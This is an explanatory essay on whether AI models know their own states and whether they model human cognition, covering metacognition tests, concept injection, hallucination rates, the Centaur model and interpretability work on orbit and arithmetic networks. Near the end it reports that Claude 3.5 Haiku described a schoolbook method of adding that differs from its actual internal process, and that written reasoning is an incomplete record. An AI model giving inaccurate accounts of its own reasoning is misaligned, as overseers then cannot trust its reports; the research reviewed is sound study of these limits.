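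A model might hand off questions that look hard without using any knowledge of itself. Ackerman controlled for this using the topic and length of each question, among other features. For some models, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Ackerman measured insight with a partial correlation, which is the association between getting a question wrong when answering alone and handing it off that remains after removing what these features predict. A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

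Many of the models scored above 0, and newer ones generally did better. But the highest score by any of the 17 models on any of the four question sets was 0.3, so such insight explained at most about 9% of the remaining variation in their choices.

This measure is harsh on a model that detects its uncertainty correctly but is uncertain about the wrong questions. Ackerman therefore used a second one, based on the probabilities that some models assign to each possible answer. The spread of these probabilities is their entropy,

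H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, H is about 0.24. If it gives each option 25%, H is 2, the maximum. Entropy predicted which questions the models passed on better than their mistakes did, with the best score reaching nearly 0.5. Like meta-d′, this asks how well the subject uses the evidence it has, not how good the evidence is.

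The models did not always use this signal well. Some hardly ever passed a question to the teammate, even when the teammate had got everything right, and OpenAI's models were especially reluctant to do so. Several also misjudged difficulty from outward signs, passing on questions that asked for a number more often than other factual questions, although they were better than average at answering them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever helped its team beat both its own solo score and the teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

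The objection about competing responses applies here too. When a model chooses its next word, the possible answers compete with the option to delegate, so the model might delegate just because no answer is strong. Ackerman ran a version in which the model chose only between "answer" and "delegate" and did not have to give the answer itself. Models could still succeed, much as Hampton's monkeys did when they had to decide before seeing the pictures.

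### Changing an answer the model cannot see

Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, measures whether a model can tell what it would have answered. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its old answer, and is told, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong. To change its answer, the model has to work out what it would have said and pick something else.

Models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason, so a neutral version of the message says only that the response got lost in transmission. If a model changes 30% of its answers after the neutral message and 65% after being told it was wrong, its score is (65 − 30)/(100 − 30) = 0.5. In the real tests, even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

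Some of those changes might involve no self-knowledge. A model could pick at random, choose something implausible or make its choices noisier. Random guessing would give chance accuracy on questions the model had previously got wrong, but all the models that changed their answers more than usual did better than chance on these. A model that avoids its own first choice should tend to move to its second. Most did, though Ackerman could not rule out that several were choosing implausible options. Several models also became less certain overall, as they would if their choices had become noisier.

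Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini performed in a way that none of these strategies could explain on both sets of multiple-choice questions. The models that did well here were generally not the ones that delegated well, so knowing whether one can answer and knowing what one would answer may be separate abilities.

A person who could predict their own answer would find that answer easiest to avoid when they were sure of it. The models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, which suggests that they were doing something else. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) also reports gaps in how language models represent their own mental states. The newest models Ackerman tested date from August 2025, and newer models did better than older ones, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

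### Planting a concept

Researchers can manipulate what is inside a language model far more precisely than what a monkey remembers. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study published in 2025. To find a pattern of internal activity that stands for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activity in response to text about the concept and subtracted its typical activity for other words. Adding the resulting list of numbers, v, to the model's activity, h, at one stage of processing gives

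h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The prompt told the model that researchers might have planted a thought in this way and asked whether it noticed one.

When Lindsey planted a thought at the best stage and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported it and named it correctly about 20% of the time. The model gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted thought, although even with a true false-alarm rate of 3%, about one in twenty runs of 100 trials would have none. The model missed the signal when it was too weak and gave confused answers when it was too strong.

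Planting "bread" makes a model more likely to mention bread, so naming the concept does not by itself show that the model noticed anything. Better evidence comes from trials in which the model said it had noticed something unusual before it named the concept, because it could not yet have inferred this from its own words. The planted activity might also have made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, but Lindsey tested it on questions whose correct answer was "no" and found no such tendency.

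The great advantage of this experiment is that the researcher knows which concept the model should notice. But even at the most favourable setting, the model failed to report four out of five planted concepts. A planted concept is also an intrusion, and a mechanism that detects intrusions may have no access to the model's ordinary processing.

### How often models guess

In practice, whether a model admits its ignorance matters more than how it detects it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them say they do not know. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a percentage of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The rates in the firm's reports from October and November 2026 vary greatly.

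| Model | Effort setting | Guesses when it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 4% |

If each model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, Astra would give about 24 wrong answers and decline the other 16. Argon would give one or two wrong answers and decline the rest.

Argon's better score may partly reflect caution rather than better insight into what it knows, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Suppose two models have equal insight, with the same internal signal separating questions they can answer from those they cannot with a d′ of 1, but the second has a much higher threshold for answering. If the first guesses on 59% of the questions it does not know, it will answer 89% of those it does know. If the second guesses on only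 4% of the questions it does not know, it will answer just 23% of those it does.

To tell whether a model is merely cautious or can recognise what it doesn't know, we would also need to know how many of the questions it declined it could have answered. Forcing it to answer everything, as Hampton and Ackerman forced their subjects to take some tests, would give a good estimate. Even a model that declined exactly the right questions might be relying on having learned during training that certain topics give it trouble, rather than detecting its own state. This may not matter to a user who wants reliable facts. It matters more if the topics change and the model has to recognise its ignorance without any familiar sign of difficulty.

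### The dispute about consciousness

People often describe their own metacognition as conscious feelings, such as doubt or the sense of having a word on the tip of the tongue, which raises the question of whether success on these tests would be evidence of consciousness. In *Nature* in 2026, the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block argued that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious, however intelligent it is, and that researchers should assume by default that it is not. Their reasons include that intelligence and consciousness are different things, that running the right computation may not be enough for consciousness, and that consciousness may depend on what brains are made of.

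Steve Fleming, a neuroscientist who studies metacognition, objects to how Seth, Block and Tononi distinguish intelligence from consciousness. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) points out that they define intelligence so broadly that it covers "doing, or performing functions". Anything a psychologist can measure then counts as intelligence. If a model matched people on every test of metacognition, this would only be more evidence of its intelligence, and no experiment could ever count as evidence that it was conscious.

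Researchers who study human consciousness compare what people can do with information they are conscious of with what they can do with information they are not conscious of. The differences suggest that consciousness is linked to certain functions, including metacognition. Fleming thinks it is an empirical question whether any of these functions need biology, and finds it arbitrary to suppose that consciousness might need it but planning or imagination could not.

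In *Could AI become conscious?*, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2026) agrees with Seth, Block and Tononi that there is no good reason to think current AI systems are conscious. But Mitchell argues that the difference between intelligence and consciousness cannot show that future systems won't be. Seth has long encouraged scientists to set aside the question of why there is any experience at all and study more tractable matters, such as attention and metacognition. Mitchell notes that neuroscientists can often describe in abstract terms how brain circuits perform such functions, without referring to what the circuits are made of. Accepting this does not require believing that the brain is a digital computer.

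The remaining claim is that the material itself matters for consciousness. Seth, Block and Tononi mention electromagnetic fields and metabolism, among other possibilities, but Mitchell finds little evidence in the article, or in Seth's and Block's longer papers, that any of these is necessary. The three may still be right, but their argument needs evidence about biology, which a broad definition of intelligence does not provide.

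Fleming accepts that fluent language makes it easy to see a mind where there is none, and expects closer testing to expose some imitations. A program might play excellent chess and then fail completely when the board gains an extra row. Tests of metacognition can similarly help to expose imitations of self-knowledge. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, at least where consciousness is concerned. *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* allows that monkeys may monitor their own decisions without full self-awareness, and Ackerman likewise separates self-awareness from the capacity for subjective experience. Fleming also questions whether so much should depend on whether a system is conscious. We might accept that an artificial system has the functions we associate with consciousness and still think that moral concern belongs to living things, because they are fragile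 and have needs.

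## Centaur: does predicting human choices reveal how people think?

Tests of metacognition examine one kind of ability, whereas Centaur is an AI model meant to predict what people do in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

The researchers built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta, on a dataset called Psych-101. It holds 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on topics such as memory, learning and gambling. The researchers rewrote the experiments by hand as text describing, step by step, what each participant saw, what they chose and what happened next. Only the participants' responses counted in training, so Centaur learned to predict those and not the surrounding text. Llama's own 70 billion parameters (the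 numbers that training normally adjusts) stayed fixed, while training adjusted a small added set equal to 0.15% of the total.

### Scoring the predictions

Centaur gives each option a probability. Its score is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the option the person chose, so a lower score is better.

Suppose a person chooses left eight times out of ten. A model that gives left a probability of 80% scores 0.22 when the person goes left and 1.61 when they go right, for an average of 0.50. A model that gives each option 50% scores 0.69 on every choice. A model that gives left 99% scores close to zero on the eight left choices but 4.61 on each of the other two, so its average is 0.93, worse than the 50% model.

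Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants and tested how well Centaur predicted their choices. They compared it with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had developed for particular tasks. They also tested it on tasks that were not in Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with the magic-carpet story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
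| Gambling on three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

For new participants, 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the option the person chose, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat these models in all but one experiment. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that the comparison disadvantaged the specialised models. Psychologists normally fit such a model to each person separately, but here each model used one set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from their earlier choices.

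The altered tasks varied in how new they were. Psych-101 included the two-step task with a story about spaceships, but not the carpet version. It had gambling tasks with two machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. On the three-machine task, the specialised model did little better than random guessing, which would score 1.10, because its parameters came from a two-machine task. Psych-101 had no logical reasoning tasks.

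Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people playing the two-step task. For each brain region, they fitted a formula that predicted the scans from the model's activity, then tested it on scans they had set aside. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's, although neither model was trained on brain data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best correlation was about 0.37. For scans of people reading sentences, Centaur's extra training raised the correlation by only 0.007. Such correlations can arise without a shared way of thinking. If a brain region becomes more active after a win, anything in the model that registers wins will help predict that region's activity.

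Centaur's uncertainty about a choice also helped predict how long people took to make it. A statistical model based on this uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for one based on Llama's uncertainty. But people tend to be slower when a choice is hard to predict, so Da Pelo and colleagues reasonably object that this result adds little to the finding that Centaur predicts choices well.

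### Using Centaur to improve a theory

Binz and colleagues give one example of how Centaur could guide psychologists. It uses an experiment in which participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them good or bad. The original study had tested three strategies, including counting the good ratings and following the most reliable expert who rated the two products differently.

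The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It suggested, among other things, that people count the good ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. This rule fitted the choices better than the original three strategies but still left a good deal to explain. It scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which is based on the negative log-likelihood but penalises extra parameters, while Centaur scored 72.5 (lower is better).

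They then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well and the new rule had predicted badly. Griffiths and two colleagues had introduced this method in 2020 under the name scientific regret minimisation. In each case, the person had chosen the product with fewer good ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. The researchers therefore replaced the either-or rule with a mixture, in which the weight on each expert's rating is

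weight = σ × (best-expert weight) + (1 − σ) × 1.

The best-expert weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, in order of reliability, and σ is how much a person relies on them. If σ is 0.8, the four ratings count for 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. A product that only the best expert likes then scores 1, while one that only the two least reliable experts like scores 0.7. The mixture predicts that people will tend to choose the first, although it has fewer good ratings. The mixture scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and anyone can understand it.

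Centaur was useful here because it showed how predictable the choices were and where the simpler rule went wrong. But the choices cannot show whether people combine two rules of thumb, as Binz and colleagues conclude, or add up all the ratings, giving better experts more weight. The mixture of rules is itself a weighted sum, so it is weakly equivalent to a weighted-sum strategy with adjustable weights. A person who never used either rule of thumb, but weighted the experts' ratings by 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, would have exactly the same chance of making each choice. The weighted-sum strategy that Binz and colleagues rejected differs only in its weights, which they fixed at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

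### Predicting choices without the task

A model can often predict people's choices without knowing what they are choosing between. If someone repeats their last choice 90% of the time, a rule that always gives repetition a 90% chance will have an average negative log-likelihood of about 0.33 (lower is better). Xie and Zhu found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns in people's sequences of choices. Centaur beat specialised models even when the researchers gave it no task, and it did poorly on other tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

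Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had matched people best. In one of them, participants learn which trees grow well in which garden. They see how leafy and branchy a tree is, press a key to plant or reject it, and find out how many points they earned. Liu and Ding altered the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of each trial.
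- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks both without instructions and with the misleading ones. When it was given only the choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

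The first two tests are weak evidence for this. Without the instructions, the text still includes the trees, the gardens and the points, which is enough to work out most of the game. The misleading instruction to press J every time conflicts with the record below it, in which participants did not always press J. Ignoring that instruction should therefore help predict their next choice.

The third test is more revealing, since nobody can learn about trees from a string of Js and Is. If a model can beat the specialised one using that string alone, a good score on the task is poor evidence that the model has captured how people learn about trees. Still, Centaur did better with the full text than with any altered version, so it does use the context. Liu and Ding suggest the improvement may be partly because the full text resembles its training data.

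### Letting Centaur play for itself

Namazova and colleagues distinguish predicting a person's next choice from generating a series of choices. Suppose a player has two slot machines. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swap after round 50. The player chooses the first machine through round 55 and the second after that. A rule that assigns a 99% probability to the player repeating their last choice predicts every round well except the first and the one where the player switches. If the same rule generates the choices, it will keep choosing one machine until it switches by chance, regardless of which machine pays out more often.

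Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices in the game better than Llama did, but when it played, it adapted less to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted at all. Llama's own play was closer to the expected pattern. (The choices that Namazova and colleagues used for comparison came from a simulated learner, so this test did not compare Centaur with people directly.)

They did use human data for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur had not been trained on. The player has to discover from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Despite its training on millions of human choices, Centaur made many more errors than people did. It kept following old rules after they had changed, and it abandoned rules that were still correct. Psychologists use this test to measure cognitive flexibility, one of the functions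 that Mineault and colleagues count as cognitive dark matter.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play for itself, with better results. In the two-step task, its simulated players ranged from model-free to model-based, as people do. In another gambling task, where players get one or six free choices, it averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues found that, in the same gambling task, Centaur failed to reproduce the main effect, that people explore more when they have more choices left to benefit from what they learn. Centaur could match the average human score without showing this effect, but the two groups' findings about exploration are harder to reconcile.

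Bowers and colleagues ran simpler tests, which the science journalist O'Grady (2025) describes in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*. According to the article, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven, and it could also be made to give response times of one millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that the model lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition.

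More training could probably make Centaur's answers look forgetful. If Psych-101 contained thousands of long lists of digits along with people's mistakes in recalling them, Centaur might learn to make similar mistakes. But it would be reproducing the effects of a limited memory without having one, because a language model has access to all the text in front of it, including the complete list.

### What the LAPITHS study adds

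Da Pelo and colleagues tested whether general language models could match Centaur without training on Psych-101. They gave five models the rules of the two-step task and a table of simulated rewards. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, while Centaur had scored 0.51. The difference between Centaur and the best of the five, Llama 4 Maverick, was not statistically significant.

However, unlike Binz and colleagues with Centaur, the researchers could not read the models' probabilities directly. They estimated them by asking for each choice 150 times and counting the answers, so the scores are not strictly comparable. A bigger problem is that the table showed the reward each option would give in the current round, which no human player knows in advance. When the researchers removed this information, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.669 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.688, hardly better than the 0.693 of a coin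 toss. The study therefore does not show that general models can do what Centaur does. A model can score fairly well with the help of information that people never had, and this cannot be detected from the score alone.

The brain comparison in the same study has a similar weakness. Three models estimated activity in 14 brain regions at each choice, after seeing an example of such activity. The best model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real scans. But this correlation is across regions, so if some regions are always active during the task and others always quiet, a model can score well by copying the example every time, without predicting how activity changes from one choice to the next. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge this and use it to argue that such correlations are weak evidence of brain-like processing. Their argument applies less to Centaur's 0.37, which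 came from predicting changes within each region.

They also checked Centaur for four features they expect in anyone who does the two-step task as humans do: learning from each result, planning with the known transitions, keeping information in memory, and having limited memory capacity. They credit Centaur only with keeping information in memory. They seem too quick to reject two of the others. They say Centaur does not learn during the game because its parameters do not change, but a language model can also adapt to the results in its input text. They rule out planning based on the network's general design, without examining what it computes.

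### Prediction and explanation

Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can agree on the time although they work differently. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) add in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of cognition should rule some things out. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. But if people's memories worked that way, Centaur could probably have learned to predict their answers just as well.

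Binz and colleagues found that, in a set of economic games, Centaur correctly predicted 64% of people's responses and 35% of artificial players' responses. But this doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' objection, because Centaur was trained on data from people and the objection is about what it could have learned from different data.

Orr and colleagues make a weaker argument when they compare the model's 70 billion parameters with the 10 million choices in Psych-101, which gives about 7,000 parameters per choice. Training on Psych-101 adjusted only about 105 million parameters, or about ten per choice. Ten per choice is still enough to fit patterns that have nothing to do with how people think.

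Centaur's defenders reasonably reply that a model can be useful to a theory without being one. In the product experiment, for example, Centaur's score showed that the existing rules were missing something predictable. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step. They propose examining its internal workings and training networks of other designs on Psych-101 to see which predict people best. The cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack calls Centaur "pretty impressive" in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, and says it is the first model to do all these tasks as a human subject would. Bowers and colleagues and Orr and colleagues both praise Psych-101 as a resource.

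*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (August 2026) sets out four steps for moving from a good match to an explanation. Researchers should give the model and people equivalent tasks, specify which of the model's outputs corresponds to which human measure, compare the two where rival theories disagree, and then compare several models to find out which features the match depends on.

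Centaur's evaluation falls short at some of these steps. Orr and colleagues note that people did the original experiments, often with pictures and time limits, while Centaur read a description. Nobody has given people the text version to see whether they behave the same way. Average scores can also hide important failures. In the two-step task, only the 30% of rounds with a rare transition distinguish planning from habit, so a model could score well overall and still get those rounds wrong.

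Centaur matches human behaviour across many experiments, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation, and under the framework this breadth counts in its favour. But people tend to repeat their earlier choices in many experiments, so a shortcut that relies on this tendency would produce the same broad success.

### More choices or different evidence

Griffiths is an author of both the Centaur paper and the proposal about cognitive dark matter, and the two projects are compatible. In Mineault and colleagues' scheme, Psych-101 is largely Z, the behaviour missing from the usual training data, because few of its laboratory choices would appear trial by trial in ordinary text. They expect Z to narrow down X, the hidden brain activity, if Z contains new information.

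Bayes' rule makes that condition precise. For two possible mechanisms, X₁ and X₂,

odds after Z = odds before Z × p(Z | X₁) / p(Z | X₂).

In the product experiment, X₁ could be a mixture of two rules of thumb and X₂ a weighted sum with the same weights. Both give any set of choices the same probability, so the fraction equals 1, and ten million more choices would leave the odds unchanged. Recording the order people look at the ratings in might change the odds, because someone who starts with the best expert may stop there, while someone who adds up all four ratings has to look at them all.

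Choices can also separate two mechanisms if the experimenter creates a situation where they produce different behaviour. While the first slot machine keeps paying, a player who learns from rewards and a player who just repeats the last choice may be indistinguishable. Suppose the machines then swap, and the learner has a 60% chance of changing machines within ten rounds while the repeater has a 5% chance. If a player changes in that time, the odds that they are a learner rather than a repeater become 12 times higher. Similarly, a game with a single swap revealed Centaur's trouble with switching, which had barely shown in its predictions of nearly a million choices by new participants.

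## Neural networks whose inner workings can be inspected

Researchers can read every number inside an artificial neural network, switch parts off and run the same input again as often as they like. They can also change one connection to see whether a habit disappears, which they cannot do in a volunteer's brain. With this access, they can guess a network's mechanism from its behaviour and then check the guess.

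### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose planetary motion as a test because they knew the true mechanism. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, then trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. The network had 109 million parameters. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes each planet stays where it was.

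A network could predict orbits this accurately without Newton's law of gravity, by fitting a curve to the path so far and extending it. Johannes Kepler likewise predicted orbits very well from the rule that planets follow ellipses, long before Newton explained why they do.

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned by training it a little further on new quantities and examining how it generalised. Many rules fit a small set of examples, so the rule a network learns from them reflects what it learned earlier. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future motion depends on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. If the network uses this state, it should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states, whatever the new quantity is.

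The researchers made 100 small datasets, each based on a different simple function of the state, and trained a copy of the network on each. For comparison, they built an "oracle" model that received the state directly. The network often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

They also tested whether the network could predict force, which in Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ a distance r apart. After training on the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system's planets, the network predicted the other forces poorly. The researchers then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and all five were nonsensical.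 One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The program recovered Newton's law every time from the oracle's predictions.

The comparison with the oracle was somewhat unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which cannot be inferred from its path because it has almost no effect on the path around a much heavier star. The oracle received the masses, while the network instead received the true force at two moments in each test orbit. But the network also failed the test on our own solar system, which avoids this problem because the researchers rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1, which cancels out the masses.

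Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Their networks, trained on lists of moves, almost always chose legal moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. It had apparently learned little more about the board than it needed to choose a legal move.

A network that does poorly on the probe may still have learned something useful about the board. The Othello version has two scores, one for treating identical boards alike and one for telling different boards apart. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with no such training scored 0.71 and 0.84. After both were then trained to judge which colour had more tiles, the first was right 96% of the time and the second 75%. The probe assigns a random 0 or 1 to each board, so an ability that helps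 with counting tiles may not help with the probe.

### Looking inside the orbit network

The probe is still a test of behaviour, although it involves extra training. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the network's internal activity and found one likely reason for its failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and nothing in the input showed that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. The network had to learn the layout of space from the data, and learned it only roughly. Its internal activity represented a circular orbit as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the network could not have calculated a force that depends on 1/r².

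Liu and colleagues then trained new networks that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training, so that the networks would learn to cope with their own small errors. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. The researchers looked for simple formulas for estimating a quantity from a network's activity, and scored them using R², where 1 is a perfect fit.

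| Past positions available | Fit for the shape of the ellipse | Fit for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction because they show how fast the planet is moving and in what direction, and gravity supplies the rest:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

Suppose a planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in 0.2 units of time, around a star at (0, 0). Without gravity, it would move in a straight line and reach (1.020, 0.199) after another 0.2 units. If gravity accelerates it towards the star at a rate of 1, it is pulled in by 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which keeps it on a circular orbit.

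The networks that could use more of the past predicted orbits better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Judging these networks by their predictions would therefore have favoured the Kepler-like network, which fitted an ellipse, over the Newton-like one, whose activity represented the force. Still, being able to calculate the force from a network's activity does not show that the network uses the force. A stronger test would be to change the activity that represents the force and see whether the predicted path changes accordingly.

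### Clock arithmetic

On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Researchers have trained small networks to do this kind of sum and then worked out how the networks do it. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found networks that turn each number into an angle and add the angles, a method now called the "clock" algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that similar networks often use another method, the "pizza" algorithm, which averages two points on the circle and then doubles the angle.

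| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Place 8 and 6 on the circle | 240° and 180° | 240° and 180° |
| Combine them | Add the angles to get 420° | Average the points, which gives an angle of 210° |
| Find the answer | 420° is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock | Double 210° to get 420°, or 2 o'clock |

The doubling is needed because pairs with the same sum can have averages on opposite sides of the circle. The average for 1 + 1 is at 30°, directly opposite 210°, but doubling either angle gives 2 o'clock.

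Behaviour can tell the two methods apart if the record includes more than the answers. A network gives every possible answer a score and picks the highest. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out the scores for an answer c to the sum a + b:

clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c)).

On a 12-hour clock, k can be 30°, the angle of one hour. Both formulas give their highest score to the right answer, but the pizza score is lower when a and b are far apart. For 1 + 1, 8 + 6 and 10 + 4, the clock formula gives the right answer a score of 1 each time. The pizza formula gives it 1, 0.87 and 0. The last score is 0 because 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle, which has no angle to double.

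A pizza network avoids this problem by using several values of k at once. *The Clock and the Pizza* studied networks that add on a clock with 59 hours. Two numbers 29 hours apart are almost opposite, so the first factor in the pizza formula is only 0.03. Doubling k raises the factor to 0.999.

*The Clock and the Pizza* also found that networks switch abruptly between the two methods as their width and their use of attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between inputs) vary. Many networks run several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel. The researchers confirmed the doubling by listing a layer's outputs for every possible input, but they did not find out how the layer did it. The 2024 study examined that layer and found that its neurons together carry out numerical integration, which approximates an area by adding up many small pieces.

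*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) then argued that clock and pizza networks follow the same algorithm at a more abstract level, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, to add 8 and 6 modulo 12, we can use their remainders when divided by 3 and 4, which are 2 and 0 for 8, and 0 and 2 for 6. Adding these gives 2 and 2, and the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 2.

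The networks can only approximate this, because 59 is a prime number. Each cluster of neurons responds to numbers at nearly equal intervals. In one pizza network, for instance, the interval was 59/15, or about 3.9, so a neuron that responded strongly to 20 also responded to 16 and 24. Each cluster narrows the answer to a few candidates, and combining clusters with different intervals leaves only one. The 2025 study found the same pattern in a clock network.

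Whether the networks use one algorithm or two therefore depends on how much detail we count as part of the algorithm. They are not strongly equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense, because clock networks multiply their inputs together and pizza networks do not. But the shared description may be more useful for explaining why both kinds of network succeed at the task.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

These networks learned one small task each. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses at least two paths in parallel. One estimates the sum to be near 92. The other works out that the sum must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

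When asked how it got the answer, however, the model described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5. It had presumably learned this explanation from text that people wrote, while training shaped its own way of adding separately. (This fits the patchy results of tests of model introspection.)

The network's answers alone would not show which method it used, and even its mistakes might not. An answer of 85 could come from forgetting to carry the 1 or from an estimate that was too low. An answer of 105 would be more informative, since it could come from an estimate that was too high but not from forgetting to carry.

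*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers traced these paths. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between words, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each word. Because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things, the researchers trained new units, called features, to reproduce the neurons' output. The training penalised having many features active at once, which encouraged each feature to represent something recognisable, such as Texas. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used 30 million features.

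The researchers build a "replacement model" by substituting the features for the neurons. In tests on a smaller language model, the replacement chose the same next word as the original about half the time. The researchers then tailor the replacement to one prompt at a time by copying the original's attention patterns, which determine how words influence one another, and adding corrections that make its output match the original's exactly.

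They can then calculate how much one feature contributes to another by multiplying the first feature's activity by the strength of the connection between them. If a Dallas feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a Texas feature has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 1. A graph of all these contributions can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes about 90% of the graph's features and 20% of the behaviour it explains.

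The corrections force the replacement model's output to match the original's on that prompt. This makes the two models weakly equivalent there, but it is no evidence that they work in the same way. To test the graph, researchers have to intervene in the original model.

The clearest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph suggested that the model first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital, while also using a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

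The method shows what information moves between words but not why the attention layers move it, and nobody can interpret the corrections. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Some checks on the graph are trivial because the researchers' interventions guarantee that certain features will respond as predicted. The researchers consider the effects on the model's final output the most important evidence because the method does not guarantee those effects.

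The evidence that the model uses the two paths for addition is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are the whole mechanism. The model could still do something like carrying in a part that the graph leaves out. Asking the model to show its working would not fill the gap, because written reasoning is an incomplete record. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

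### When inspection leaves several explanations

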